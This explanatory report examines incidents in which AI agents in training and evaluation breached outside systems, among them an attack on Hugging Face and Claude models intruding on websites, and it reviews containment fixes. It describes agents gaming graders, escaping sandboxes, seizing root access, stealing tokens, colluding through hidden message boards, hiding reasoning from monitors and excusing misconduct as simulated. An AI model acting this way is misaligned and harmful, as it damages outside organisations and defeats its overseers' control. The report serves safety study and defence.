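Exploiting a flaw to run commands on someone else's server is a breach by any definition, and bypassing a token requirement usually is too. Submitting false information through a web form generally isn't, because the site invites anyone to fill in the form, but it can still waste people's time or mislead them. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) describes one such submission, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 told a local police department that it might have information about a homicide and that it recalled seeing someone who matched the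 description.

Anthropic says these cases had minimal impact and were much less severe than the earlier incidents. It withheld the names of the organizations and many of the details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, so outsiders can't easily check that judgement. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

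## Whether rewarded cheating leads to breaches

The attacks on Hugging Face and on the companies in the Irregular exercises took place in evaluations, which score a model without changing it, so training didn't reinforce them. But earlier training may have rewarded the models for getting past obstacles in unauthorized ways, which would help explain their later attacks on real systems. OpenAI and Anthropic have both searched their training records for signs of such rewards, and Anthropic has also tested the idea in an experiment.

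A breach during training harms the victim. If the agent then passes its task, the reward also makes the model more likely to do similar things in later episodes, so what began as a rare accident could become common behavior.

### How a rare act becomes common

Geodesic, a research group that studies how a model's starting habits affect its later training, shows how this works with a toy model in which an agent chooses among a few actions. Each update changes an action's weight in proportion to how often the agent takes it, multiplied by how much its reward exceeds the agent's current average. An action the agent never tries gets no reinforcement, however high its reward would be.

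If there are only two actions, honest work and a breach, the rule becomes

ΔL = c × g × p × (1 − p)

- p is the share of attempts in which the agent commits the breach.
- L is the log-odds of a breach, ln(p / (1 − p)), and ΔL is how much one update changes it.
- g is the average reward for a breach minus the average reward for honest work.
- c sets how fast the agent learns.

The table is an illustration with invented starting shares. It sets c to 10 and assumes that a breach always earns full reward. In the "mostly solvable" column, honest work succeeds 80% of the time, as in one of Geodesic's examples, so g is 0.2. On impossible tasks, honest work earns nothing, so g is 1.

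| Updates | Impossible tasks, starting at 5% | Mostly solvable tasks, starting at 5% | Impossible tasks, starting at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 1% |
| 1 | 8% | 5.5% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 15% | 6% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 38% | 7% | 1.4% |
| 4 | 87% | 8% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 95% | 9% | 1.8% |

The last column reaches 5% after nine updates and 95% after 14. An agent that started at 0.1% would need about 90 updates to reach 1%. Averaging over many episodes therefore delays the growth of a rare breach but doesn't prevent it, as long as the breach keeps earning more reward than the alternative. A developer who checked only the early updates would see almost no growth.

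The number of updates means little because c is arbitrary. Algorithms that give extra weight to rare successes would also shorten the slow stage. Real training samples a limited number of attempts, so a rare breach may never occur, or may occur early by chance and quickly become common. In Geodesic's simulations, runs with the same starting point sometimes ended with different habits for this reason.

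An agent that behaves well early in training can still learn to cheat later. When Geodesic made the cheat very unlikely at the start, the agent learned the honest method first. But that method could earn at most 80% of the reward, so once the agent had mastered it, only cheating could raise its score. With enough further training, the agent switched to cheating.

Geodesic warns that its toy models don't prove that language models behave like this. The *Beam Model Technical Report* offers some evidence that they do, using an equation of the same form. Beam's developers fitted the learning constant on one training run and used it to forecast how much each part of the reward would rise in others. Across 318 runs, the forecasts had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains. But these forecasts were for reward scores, and breaches may be too rare for such forecasts to be much use.

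### An exploit or a habit

If training reinforced only a particular exploit, fixing the flaw would end the problem. The flaw that lets an agent read the answers in one environment won't exist in the next, and certainly not on Hugging Face's servers. Rewarded cheating can cause breaches elsewhere only if the model learns something more general, such as a habit of probing its surroundings or of prioritizing the score over the task.

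The reward alone can't prevent this. An agent that writes good code to help the user gets the same reward as one that writes good code to please the grader. In another of Geodesic's toy models, two agents like these are indistinguishable throughout training and behave differently only in a new situation. Which kind emerges depends on which motive was more common at the start.

A habit can also spread through training without helping to earn reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) describes how reinforcement learning amplifies traits that the reward doesn't target. Its mathematics leads to the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which relates the spread of a trait to how it covaries with reproductive success. In training, reward takes the place of reproductive success. If agents that try every password they find also happen to solve more tasks,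 training will make password-trying more common even when the passwords contribute nothing. Something like ROME's cryptocurrency mining could spread this way, though nobody has shown that it did.

Training may favour a general habit of working out what the grader wants over any particular exploit, because an exploit earns reward in one environment while the habit earns it in nearly all of them. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that more varied training will favour strategies that work across environments, including seeking reward.

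*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether this happens in a real training run. They took four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one run that included no safety training. Using synthetic documents, they taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and that its users or developers wanted another. The later versions sided more with the grader.

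vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. One person's replication during a training course can't overturn the o3 result, and the two models' training may have differed too much for a fair comparison. But it does suggest that reinforcement learning doesn't automatically make a model care about its grader.

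### What OpenAI found in its training runs

After the July attacks, OpenAI reviewed the chains of thought, actions and final outputs from the training of the models involved. It examined millions of episodes across its past training and evaluation runs. In two of the training episodes it describes, the model earned reward for the kind of action an intruder takes.

In one case, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It could send inputs to a hidden copy and compare the outputs with its own. The agent found a flaw that let it write files into the environment where the hidden copy was stored, which gave it direct access to that copy. It submitted an exact duplicate and earned a reward.

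This wasn't a breach under the working definition, because the boundary protected only the score. But the agent did more than open an exposed file. It used a software flaw to reach a system it had no permission to enter, and training then made the model more inclined to do so again.

In the other episode, an agent had to publish a post on a social media site running on its own machine, and the post had to show a particular update time. The site had no way to set the time. The agent searched its environment extensively and found that its browser was running as root. It used the browser to rewrite the file that controls who may act as root, which gave it full control of the machine, and then changed the time. It also earned a reward.

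Whether this was cheating is debatable, since the post did end up showing the time that the instructions demanded. The reward was harmful either way, because the task was faulty and the model learned that taking over the machine works when the normal tools don't.

According to OpenAI, this sort of probing was especially common when tools or internet access were missing or broken. This fits the illustration, because honest work on such tasks earns little or nothing. OpenAI tries to repair faulty tasks, but says it is hard to catch them all at the scale of its training because of unstable infrastructure and subtle misconfigurations.

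OpenAI also measured how these behaviours changed during training:

- Cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident. The vast majority consisted of finding answers on public websites or in version history.
- Out-of-bounds probing of infrastructure increased over the part of one training run that OpenAI charted.
- Unauthorized communication between agents stayed roughly level in that kind of review, but its more serious forms, such as sharing data that agents weren't supposed to share, rose sharply.

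The last finding suggests that developers should track how serious unauthorized messages are, as well as how many there are. A count alone would have shown no change while the messages were getting worse. Still, OpenAI plotted the serious cases on an enlarged scale, so they were probably a small share of episodes even at the end.

The communication also seems to have grown partly out of good behaviour. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and it believes they carried the habit over to situations where the tool was turned off. Some agents first wrote notes to shared systems as a memory aid or to test whether they could. Others found the notes, inferred that other agents were present, and began to ask for answers. OpenAI says training then reinforced this. Training can therefore teach a model something that later contributes to a breach even without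 rewarding cheating.

The two individual episodes are stronger evidence about the effect of rewards than the rising rates. Models become more capable during training, so an agent might probe more often and more successfully even if the rewards for probing didn't make it more willing to probe. The mix of tasks may also have changed. To separate these explanations, a developer would need to train the same model with and without the faulty rewards.

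All of this also comes from OpenAI alone, because METR excluded the training incidents from its investigation. OpenAI has some reason to prefer an explanation based on faulty tasks, because it can fix those, though the findings do not make it look good.

### Eighty environments open to cheating

Anthropic reported in November 2025 that models that learn to reward hack can become misaligned in other ways. In August 2026 it described an experiment much closer to the summer's incidents, in a post called *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker* and a shorter summary. Anthropic deliberately trained an Opus-class model on 80 real training environments that allowed cheating. Models had exploited some of these environments in actual training runs, and reviewers had found the others exploitable.

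The resulting model strongly pursued high scores, even when that meant doing potentially harmful things. It tampered with its own reward function, gave advice on building biological weapons when this would satisfy a grader, and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so that it could cheat on a task.

In the break-in scenarios, another language model simulated the results of every command, so no real system was at risk. The trained model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated machines, including some belonging to outsiders. Anthropic then ran the same scenarios on the model from before the extra training and on several released models, and none misbehaved to the same degree.

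In September, Anthropic published figures for a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack, and identified the specially trained model as a variant of Claude Opus 4.8. The scenario worked as follows:

1. The model gets a capture-the-flag task that it can't complete honestly, along with a warning that exploiting an unrelated flaw doesn't count.
2. It can find a message board on a package server, where other agents have left notes about attacking Hugging Face.
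3. To reach the flag, it has to take over the package server, which gives it a way onto the internet.
4. It then has to upload a malicious dataset to Hugging Face, steal a token that the dataset exposes, and use the token to read private data.

The specially trained variant attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while eight production models, including the ordinary Opus 4.8, never did. Anthropic deliberately kept the exploits easy, so the difference reflects the models' tendency to attack rather than their hacking skill.

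This is the best available evidence that rewarded cheating can lead to breaches, because Anthropic changed the training and compared the model before and after. The model did not need any of the 80 environments to involve Hugging Face, or any other outside company, to learn to attack one, so it evidently learned something broader than a set of exploits.

How much this explains about ordinary models is less clear. All 80 environments were open to cheating, while a normal training run mixes flawed environments with many sound ones, and a smaller share of flawed environments may not have the same effect. The message board also included instructions for the attack, so the scenario tested whether a model would join in, which is easier than coming up with the idea.

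The figures are also rough. The uncertainty range for the 38% is about 26% to 52%, as expected from around 50 runs. If Anthropic ran each of the other models about as often, a model that scored zero could still have a true rate of up to about 6%.

A model can also evidently commit a real breach without showing the tendency that the simulation measures. Mythos 5 was one of the eight models that scored zero, yet it had already entered a real security company's database after publishing a harmful package. Perhaps Mythos 5 needed to believe it was in a simulation of the whole internet, or perhaps the real exercise offered an easier first step.

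### The rollback and the spring review

Anthropic had seen rewarded cheating in its normal training well before the experiment. In February 2026, during the reinforcement learning of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had apparently learned this from environments whose prompts did mention one. The model was also gaming a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers.

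Anthropic discarded three days of training, went back to a copy of the model from before the behaviour appeared, and changed the environments. This worked because the notes were visible and somebody noticed them quickly. A model that had learned to probe its sandbox only when its tools broke would have given fewer signs.

By spring, Anthropic was building new environments faster than it could check them. Automated tools reviewed every environment, but a person had to settle each warning. Anthropic also discovered that it had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought in a fraction of its runs. Developers try hard to avoid this because it can teach a model to hide its reasoning, and most of what OpenAI and Anthropic know about these incidents comes from that reasoning.

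In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of those environments for reward hacks, broken tasks or misconfigurations. It reinstated the flagged environments only after repairs, and it had every repaired environment recertified.

That figure doesn't mean that models cheated in 10% of episodes, because some of the environments were merely broken and a model may never have found the loophole in others. The figure could also be too low, since Anthropic says that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed genuine problems as false alarms and that some flawed environments escape detection. Even so, it is a high proportion for a company that had been building tools to catch these problems since Claude Sonnet 3.7.

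Anthropic suspects that this work prevented more serious incidents and that the remaining flaws contributed to those that occurred. Both claims fit the experiment, but neither has been tested directly. To check them, Anthropic would need to know how a production model would have behaved in the Irregular exercises if every training environment had been sound, or if nobody had repaired any.

### Where the simple story fails

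If rewarded cheating were the whole explanation, the bad behaviour in the Claude incidents should have become more common as training went on. Anthropic checked whether this happened with biased reasoning, which it considers the most worrying part of the Mythos 5 incident. It used language models to find training episodes in which a model recognized a rule, argued its way around it, and broke it.

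| Model | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.9% | 2.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 4.1% | 2.1% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 3.4% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 2.5% | 2.5% |

The rate fell clearly in two models and barely changed in the others. Anthropic found no single root cause and concluded that its environments didn't directly encourage the behaviour. Most cases were also much milder than the incident. The most common type in Mythos 5, at 42% of flagged episodes, was deciding that the tests wouldn't check a rule. Only 0.5% involved the excuse that nothing was real, which Mythos 5 used when it attacked PyPI.

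A narrower search found behaviour more like the incident. In some computer-use tasks whose intended solution was unavailable, Mythos 5 guessed large numbers of passwords, reset the passwords of other accounts and bypassed logins. It justified this by saying that the websites were simulated, which was true. Such behaviour appeared in about 0.025% of all its training episodes. In the most affected group of tasks, the rate fell from 0.65% of episodes early in training to 0.14% late in training.

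These were practice for a breach, and they became rarer. But the model may also have learned from them to assume that it is in a simulation, which has little to do with rewards for cheating. Most training environments are simulations, so a model that assumes this will usually be right. Anthropic suggests that this may bias its models towards the same conclusion whenever they are unsure. Removing every loophole from training wouldn't correct that assumption, because the environments would still be simulations.

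This evidence doesn't rule out the rewards as a contributing cause. They might have preserved a habit that would otherwise have disappeared faster, and Anthropic says it is unclear how closely the mild cases relate to the severe one. Biased reasoning is also only one of the two faults Anthropic identified. It suspects that reward hacking is the main reason some models are worse than others about trying to leave the sandbox, but it hasn't confirmed this.

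What a developer rewards probably matters more than how much reinforcement learning a model gets. In Anthropic's simulated programming jobs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to escape the sandbox in 70% of runs, more often than any of the newer models tested. Thaman also found that exploit rates depended heavily on the style of a model's later training.

Leaving some environments out of training may also have mattered. Anthropic had built environments in which a legitimate obstacle made the task impossible, and the model earned a reward only if it accepted failure without trying to get around the obstacle. In the earlier formula, this makes g negative, so the breach should die out. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with these environments and one without. It released the version trained without them, partly because employees found it more usable and partly because the environments seemed to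 make the model lazy.

Anthropic now calls this a mistake. In a later experiment, it took a copy of Mythos 5 from partway through training and continued training it on a wider set of such environments. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher means more biased reasoning, the copy's average score fell from 5.2 to 2.8, while the released Mythos 5 ended at 4.1. The original comparison is less clear because training for the version that became Mythos 5 also penalized unnecessary questions. That could have discouraged useful questions too, such as whether a target was real.

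### Persistence, time and tasks with no solution

OpenAI also attributes the Hugging Face attack to more than rewarded cheating. It describes a rare combination of impossible tasks, models that kept working for a very long time, and messages from other agents that drew the models away from their goal. Most of the tasks discussed on the message board had never been solved by any model. METR also found that the agents that turned to cheating usually had impossible tasks.

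Training alone can't explain that pattern, because agents running the same model had the same training whether or not their tasks were possible. The difference in their behavior must have come mostly from the tasks, the time they had and what they read on the board.

Training didn't make a breach inevitable, because the instructions and software the model ran with also made a large difference. After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises systems outside the scope of an ExploitGym task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and software of OpenAI's released products instead of the simpler research setup.

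But these causes are hard to separate from the rewards. A model is persistent largely because developers reward it for solving hard problems, and persistence gives it more chances to find a way out. An agent that has run out of legitimate approaches will fall back on whatever has worked before. For the model behind the Hugging Face attack, what had worked before sometimes included breaking into the machine blocking it.

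## How training and testing can be contained

Developers can fix a cheat after seeing it, but they have to prevent a breach or stop it before it takes effect. Removing the training tasks that reward break-ins should make agents less inclined to attack, but nobody can yet show that the inclination is gone. The environment therefore has to contain even an agent that tries to get out.

### What repairing a scorer achieves

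Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, began by measuring how many benchmark tasks needed repair. They told three models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4) to pass 1,968 command-line tasks from five benchmarks without doing the work. On 323 tasks (16%), at least one model succeeded, even though none could read the scorer's code. Because the models were told to cheat, this figure doesn't show how often they would do so unprompted.

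Many tasks had several loopholes. In one, the agent had to set up a virtual display with three screen sizes. Agents passed by installing empty packages with the right names, starting a dummy process that looked like the display program, or replacing the command that reports screen sizes with a script that printed the expected answer. Fixing any one loophole would have left the other two open.

Zhong and colleagues therefore automated the repairs. One AI agent looks for a way to cheat, a second changes the scorer to reject it, and a third checks that honest work still passes. They repeat this up to ten times per task. The cheating agent can read the scorer's code, which helps it find flaws sooner. On one task that rewarded fast code, it slowed down the program its own code had to beat, which produced a reported speed-up of more than 93,000 times. No agent found this trick in 49 attempts without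 the scorer's code.

The repairs worked much better on KernelBench, where agents write fast code for graphics processors, than on Terminal Bench. Zhong and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro attack the repaired scorers with cheats that other people had published. Its success rate fell from 62% to 0% on KernelBench, but only from 50% to 39% on 77 Terminal Bench tasks. The repairs probably worked better on KernelBench because all its tasks share one scorer, so each repair protects every task, while Terminal Bench tasks share much less of their testing code.

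Developers can improve scorers by trial and error because a model that cheats in an isolated copy of a test harms nobody. But even a perfect scorer would not have secured OpenAI's package server or stopped ROME from opening a tunnel.

### No way out through the network

Cutting the sandbox off from the internet would have stopped the Claude incidents in the Irregular exercises, as well as ROME's tunnel and mining. It would not have stopped o1-preview's exploit, because that model never left the test infrastructure.

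Irregular and Anthropic both thought their exercises were offline, so whoever runs an exercise also needs to check that it really is offline. Some organizations test Anthropic's unreleased models without the usual hacking filters, and Anthropic now asks all of them to verify the sandbox before each evaluation. By default, the sandbox should connect only to the model, and the keys for that connection should stay outside the sandbox.

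OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct internet connection in July, but the package server did. A ban on outbound traffic has to cover every service an agent can reach, or the agent can use one of them as a relay. OpenAI first kept the server but restricted the requests it accepted, and agents regained internet access within two days. OpenAI has since removed the server from its sandbox environment.

High-risk work at OpenAI may still use a cached web service when a job requires it, and other work can get live web pages through the same service case by case. In May, agents misused WebCache, OpenAI's earlier service for controlled web access, to create repositories on Hugging Face with strangers' tokens. A service that only returned stored pages wouldn't allow that, but one that fetches live pages still needs strict limits on what agents can send.

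### No shared services, and nothing left behind

If agents had not shared a package server, they could not have built their message boards there or taken over a machine that other agents used. Isolation would also have helped in the case of o1-preview, which got its flag through an interface that controlled every container on the host. In the Irregular exercises, each Claude model worked alone and attacked outsiders directly, so separating the agents would have changed little.

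Shared credentials are a related problem. Separate, download-only credentials that expired at the end of each episode would have hindered OpenAI's first message board and the June takeover, but not the July board.

Starting each episode on a fresh machine doesn't help if agents can store their work on a shared server. OpenAI would have had to replace the package server as well, and change the stolen signing key in case an agent had kept a copy elsewhere. Fresh machines also don't remove what agents leave on other people's systems, such as the GitHub accounts that later agents reused in the UK test. Nor do they prevent a breach that a single agent completes in one episode, as Claude did at several companies.

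### Stronger walls than a container

A container is a fairly weak barrier against a skilled agent. Marchand and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, built SandboxEscapeBench to measure how well models can escape one. They put each container inside a virtual machine and hid a flag on that machine, outside the container. An agent that escapes the container can read the flag but is still inside the virtual machine, so it can't reach the computer that runs the test.

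The team deliberately gave each of the 18 tasks a known weakness. Some are mistakes in the container's settings, and others are flaws in the kernel or in the software that manages containers. In the first tests, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 escaped in about half of their attempts, many of which cost around a dollar. They did best against settings mistakes, including an exposed Docker interface like the one o1-preview had found, and never succeeded at the two hardest levels.

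A few months later, Claude Mythos Preview escaped at least once in every task. A token budget 40 times as large may explain part of this improvement. In all 14 of its failed attempts, the model crashed the sandbox while trying to break out.

These results don't show that models can escape from a well-configured container with up-to-date software. The team told the models to escape, planted a weakness for them to find and didn't monitor them. But the models also found four routes the team hadn't planned, two of which relied on default login details left in the virtual machine. Other developers will probably overlook default passwords too, since even people building a test of sandbox escapes did.

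According to Marchand and colleagues, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommends a virtual machine as the minimum, with a container inside it. OpenAI now requires virtual machines for high-risk or untrusted model code. Virtual machines would have been of limited help in the known cases, because o1-preview used an open interface and didn't need to break through the container, and a package request can leave even the strongest sandbox if the rules allow it.

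In the kernel attack on July 19, agents escaped from one of the package server's own containers, so a virtual machine around each agent's sandbox would not have stopped the escape. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) extends the stronger isolation to software that an agent could compromise through its output, which would cover a server like this one.

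Developers can test their sandboxes much as Zhong and colleagues tested scorers. Anthropic asks its partners to have the model inspect the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses and then try to escape, under close supervision and without internet access. If the model escapes, it should stop and report it. Ideally, the test takes place inside a second sandbox, as in SandboxEscapeBench.

This finds only the holes that today's model can find. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, METR's Ajeya Cotra calls it a "losing battle" to focus only on securing test environments, because agents will be much more capable in six months. That is a strong argument against relying on sandboxes alone, but a weaker one against removing connections, since even a more capable agent can't use a service that has been removed. Developers can also use the newer models to look for holes, but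 an agent needs only one important hole that they haven't found and fixed.

### Fewer reasons to leave

Most of the agents in these cases looked for another way to complete the task after the intended one failed. Anthropic now asks its partners to confirm that every exercise can be solved in principle. That check would have caught the container that never started in o1-preview's test, and it would have removed much of the reason for the attack on Hugging Face.

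Checking tasks before they start can't catch those that break later, as two of the Claude exercises did, so agents also need a working way to give up.

Some tests can't meet the requirement without losing their purpose. Marchand and colleagues checked each of their tasks with a script that solves it, but nobody has such a script for many of ExploitGym's hardest tasks. Removing every unsolved task would also remove the ones that only a stronger model could solve. Letting agents quit without penalty allows those tasks to stay, but it won't stop every agent from leaving the scope, since some agents in the UK test did so without needing to.

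Anthropic also recommends phrasing boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than telling the agent that it has no access. If the sandbox leaks, the instruction still applies, but a statement that the agent has no access becomes false and gives it a reason to think that whatever it reaches must be simulated. Clearer wording would probably have helped more with Claude Opus 4.7, which assumed it had permission, than with the OpenAI agents that knew Hugging Face was out of scope.

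Instructions can still have a large effect. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, a product setup that included them could cut attacks on out-of-scope systems more than a hundredfold. But OpenAI doesn't give the starting rate. If 1 run in 10 had included such an attack, a hundredfold cut would still leave about ten attacks in 10,000 runs, and the instructions would not make the sandbox any better at stopping them.

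### Stopping an action in time

A monitor can prevent harm only if it acts before the attack takes effect. Anthropic's new classifier checks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment, and for unexpected internet access. It blocks such actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person.

OpenAI's system relies more on people. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI aims to alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes. If the teams can't rule out a real problem in another 30 minutes, they are supposed to pause the run. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody responds.

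An hour is a long time in an attack like the one in July. Agents posted Hugging Face's production credentials on their message board 26 minutes after a server first disclosed its private files. A monitor that detected only the disclosure could have alerted OpenAI's staff too late. OpenAI says its current system would have caught earlier activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible because the agents had been probing systems for days, but it assumes that the responders would have understood the warning, which they didn't on June 27.

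Anthropic tested several kinds of monitor on its three main incidents:

| Monitor | Result |
|---|---|
| New live monitors that block actions | Caught the behaviour reliably |
| Hacking filters from the released Claude Fable 5 | Would have blocked all three incidents |
| Classifiers that block dangerous actions in Claude Code, its coding product | Would have blocked two |
| New monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards | Would have missed the Mythos 5 incident but caught the others |

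A monitor that checked only Mythos 5's actions, not its claim that everything was simulated, could have detected that the model was publishing a harmful package on a public registry. The successful results are less conclusive because Anthropic already knew about these incidents when it ran the tests, and a new kind of attack may look different.

A model's reasoning may also become less useful as evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers told it to carry out sabotage. OpenAI also found that Astra broke security rules less often than Sol overall, so a model can become harder to monitor even as its behavior improves.

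Blocking is more complicated during training. If the model loses reward when an action is blocked, it may learn to avoid attacks, or to attack in ways the classifier doesn't recognize. Anthropic modified the classifier for its training environments to avoid rewarding evasion, but hasn't explained how.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

Both companies tightened their environments in the summer of 2026, and Anthropic had started a wider security effort in April.

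| Area | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Outbound connections | Removes or narrows them across research clusters, with two separate layers of control for high-risk work | Blocks them by default on its computing clusters and in hacking tests |
| Shared services | Removed the package server from its sandbox environment and is isolating, restricting or replacing other services | Retired some shared internal services |
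| Sandboxes | Virtual machines for high-risk or untrusted code | Stronger isolation for high-risk hacking tests |
| Live monitoring | Pages staff, who can stop the run | Blocks the action and ends the task |
| Tasks and prompts | More training against unauthorized actions | Solvable tasks and explicit limits in hacking tests |
| Training pauses | Two weeks for its latest models intended for release | Several weeks for higher-risk environments |

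OpenAI's August plan is strongest on network design. One set of controls applies at the sandbox and another across the cluster, and OpenAI is adding limits to keep a compromised service from changing its own network rules. The plan doesn't include a rule against impossible tasks in evaluations, even though OpenAI lists them among the causes of the July attack. Anthropic's plan does more about the tasks themselves, which makes sense because its models had mostly encountered open connections and broken exercises.

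According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI restarted one large training run on August 28 under the new requirements, while some smaller experiments remained on hold. By the time it released Astra in September, OpenAI also required new models to pass alignment tests before staff could use them internally. Anthropic went further on internet access in October, after it found the milder intrusions on real websites. It restricted access for its internal evaluations and planned better monitoring and more frequent reports on how its models behave, according to Newsradio 95 WXTK's *Anthropic Halts Internet Access Amid AI Model Issues* (2026).

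### Layers that fail together

Anthropic admits that it relied largely on one layer of containment, the configuration of the environment. Adding layers helps only if they cover different routes, or if one layer still works when another on the same route fails.

In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) had agents running on two small models improve a machine-learning program. The agents could cheat by changing the scoring code or by reading the hidden test data, and protecting either one left the other exposed. A scripted attacker succeeded in every episode against either defence alone and in none against both together, so a developer needs both just to close these two routes.

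Barriers on the same route can back each other up, but only if they don't share a weakness. Three independent barriers that each let through 1 run in 1,000 together let through only 1 in a billion. But if a configuration error opens all three at once in 1 run in 10,000, the chance of a breach is about 1 in 10,000, or 100,000 times higher. Adding a fourth barrier with the same weakness would barely reduce that chance.

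Two barriers can share an administrator account, a configuration file or a service that both trust. A monitor can have the same weaknesses as the agent it watches if both run on similar models. Developers therefore gain more from a firewall configured by a different team on different equipment than from another check inside the sandbox.

### A simulation of layered controls

*Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* estimates the effect of layering controls, using a simulation in which an outside organization suffers harm only if the agent cheats, escapes, gains usable access, keeps it long enough to act, and avoids detection. The researchers simulated 100,000 runs for each of four sets of controls. The last two columns below apply the formula for independent runs to their results.

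| Controls | Incidents per run | At least one in 100 runs | At least one in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 2.5% | 92% | Over 99.9% |
| Strong network isolation only | 1.9% | 85% | Over 99.9% |
| Strong monitoring only | 1.1% | 67% | Over 99.9% |
| Strong controls at every layer | 0.3% | 26% | 95% |

The researchers chose every input themselves, so none of these percentages estimates the risk at a real company. They varied all the coefficients by up to 25% in 300 further trials, and the layered controls performed best each time. The ranking therefore doesn't depend on the exact coefficients, but it may still depend on how the researchers built the model.

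The small benefit of network isolation, for example, comes largely from one equation:

log-odds of escape = −2.2 + 2.1 × capability + 1.4 × isolation weakness

The simulation is poor evidence that monitoring matters more than isolation, for two reasons. First, it understates how well isolation can work. An agent of average capability (0.625) has a 63% chance of escaping with the weakest possible isolation, and still has a 29% chance with perfect isolation, where the weakness is zero. A sandbox with no route out would do much better. Second, monitoring affects two of the model's five stages, while isolation affects only one.

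In the simulation, the stages share only two influences, capability and monitoring. The researchers acknowledge that in a real system one misconfiguration could weaken isolation, credentials and monitoring together. Layered controls would then help less than the simulation suggests.

The last row uses assumed inputs, but it shows how a small risk per run can add up. Cutting the rate from 2.5% to 0.3% prevents almost nine incidents in ten, yet a developer that makes 1,000 independent runs still has a 95% chance of at least one. Keeping that chance below 1% would require a rate of about 1 in 100,000, which is 300 times lower than with the layered controls. The simulation draws new control strengths for every run, whereas a real developer uses much the same controls throughout. The developer's actual chance of an incident could therefore be far below 95% if those controls are good, or close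 to 100% if they share a serious flaw.

### What containment costs

Closed environments make some tests less realistic, which is why the UK institute had given its agents internet access. Anthropic still considers exceptions for outside testers, but first works with them to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope. Testing a model with its product's instructions and filters may also fail to measure the most the model can do. If a monitor stops a run early, the tester can't tell whether the attack would have worked.

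Agents also lose useful tools. Without a package server, a developer has to install everything in advance, and an agent that needs something else is left with another impossible task. The developer then has to catch the problem or let the agent quit.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, although this varies a lot between jobs. In Atinafu and Cohen's experiments, protecting the scoring code lengthened the typical episode by 25% to 31%. The full set of protections added only about 2% when the agent left the code alone, so most of the extra time came from agents repeatedly making changes that triggered new checks.

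Delays may be the largest drawback. Besides its two-week pause, OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned training run in mid-August, along with many other jobs that didn't yet meet the new requirements. Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features.

Developers can limit these costs by reserving the strictest controls for the riskiest work. OpenAI applies them to Astra and to all hacking-related jobs. But the first OpenAI agent known to have attacked the package server was filling in a spreadsheet, and ROME began mining while being trained as a general coding model. OpenAI's monitoring now applies to all training and evaluation with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, so it would cover the spreadsheet task but not a model as weak as ROME.

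## Detection, notification and liability

When an agent cheats inside its own sandbox, only the developer needs to know. If it breaches an outside organization, that organization also needs to know what happened so that it can respond properly, by replacing stolen passwords, finding out what the agent copied and perhaps warning its customers. The organization may also sue, even if such breaches are rare.

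Data-breach laws generally require the organization that held the data to notify the people affected. That works if the organization discovers the breach itself. But when the intruder is a test agent, the agent's developer may know first.

### How two companies found the same attack

Hugging Face disclosed the July intrusion without knowing who was behind it. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company first tried to respond using Anthropic's Opus and Fable models. Safeguards that the attacking agents did not have blocked much of this work, so the team switched to an open model from Z.ai, a Chinese company.

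According to OpenAI, it took four more days to connect the attack to its own tests:

- **July 16:** Hugging Face published its disclosure.
- **July 17:** OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data.
- **July 19:** A monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity in OpenAI's research systems. Responders traced it to ExploitGym but saw no link to Hugging Face.
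- **July 20:** Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files from the outside storage account that agents had used, and contacted Hugging Face. It had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. Its investigators had also come across the same storage account and the hostname of OpenAI's package server.
- **July 21:** OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

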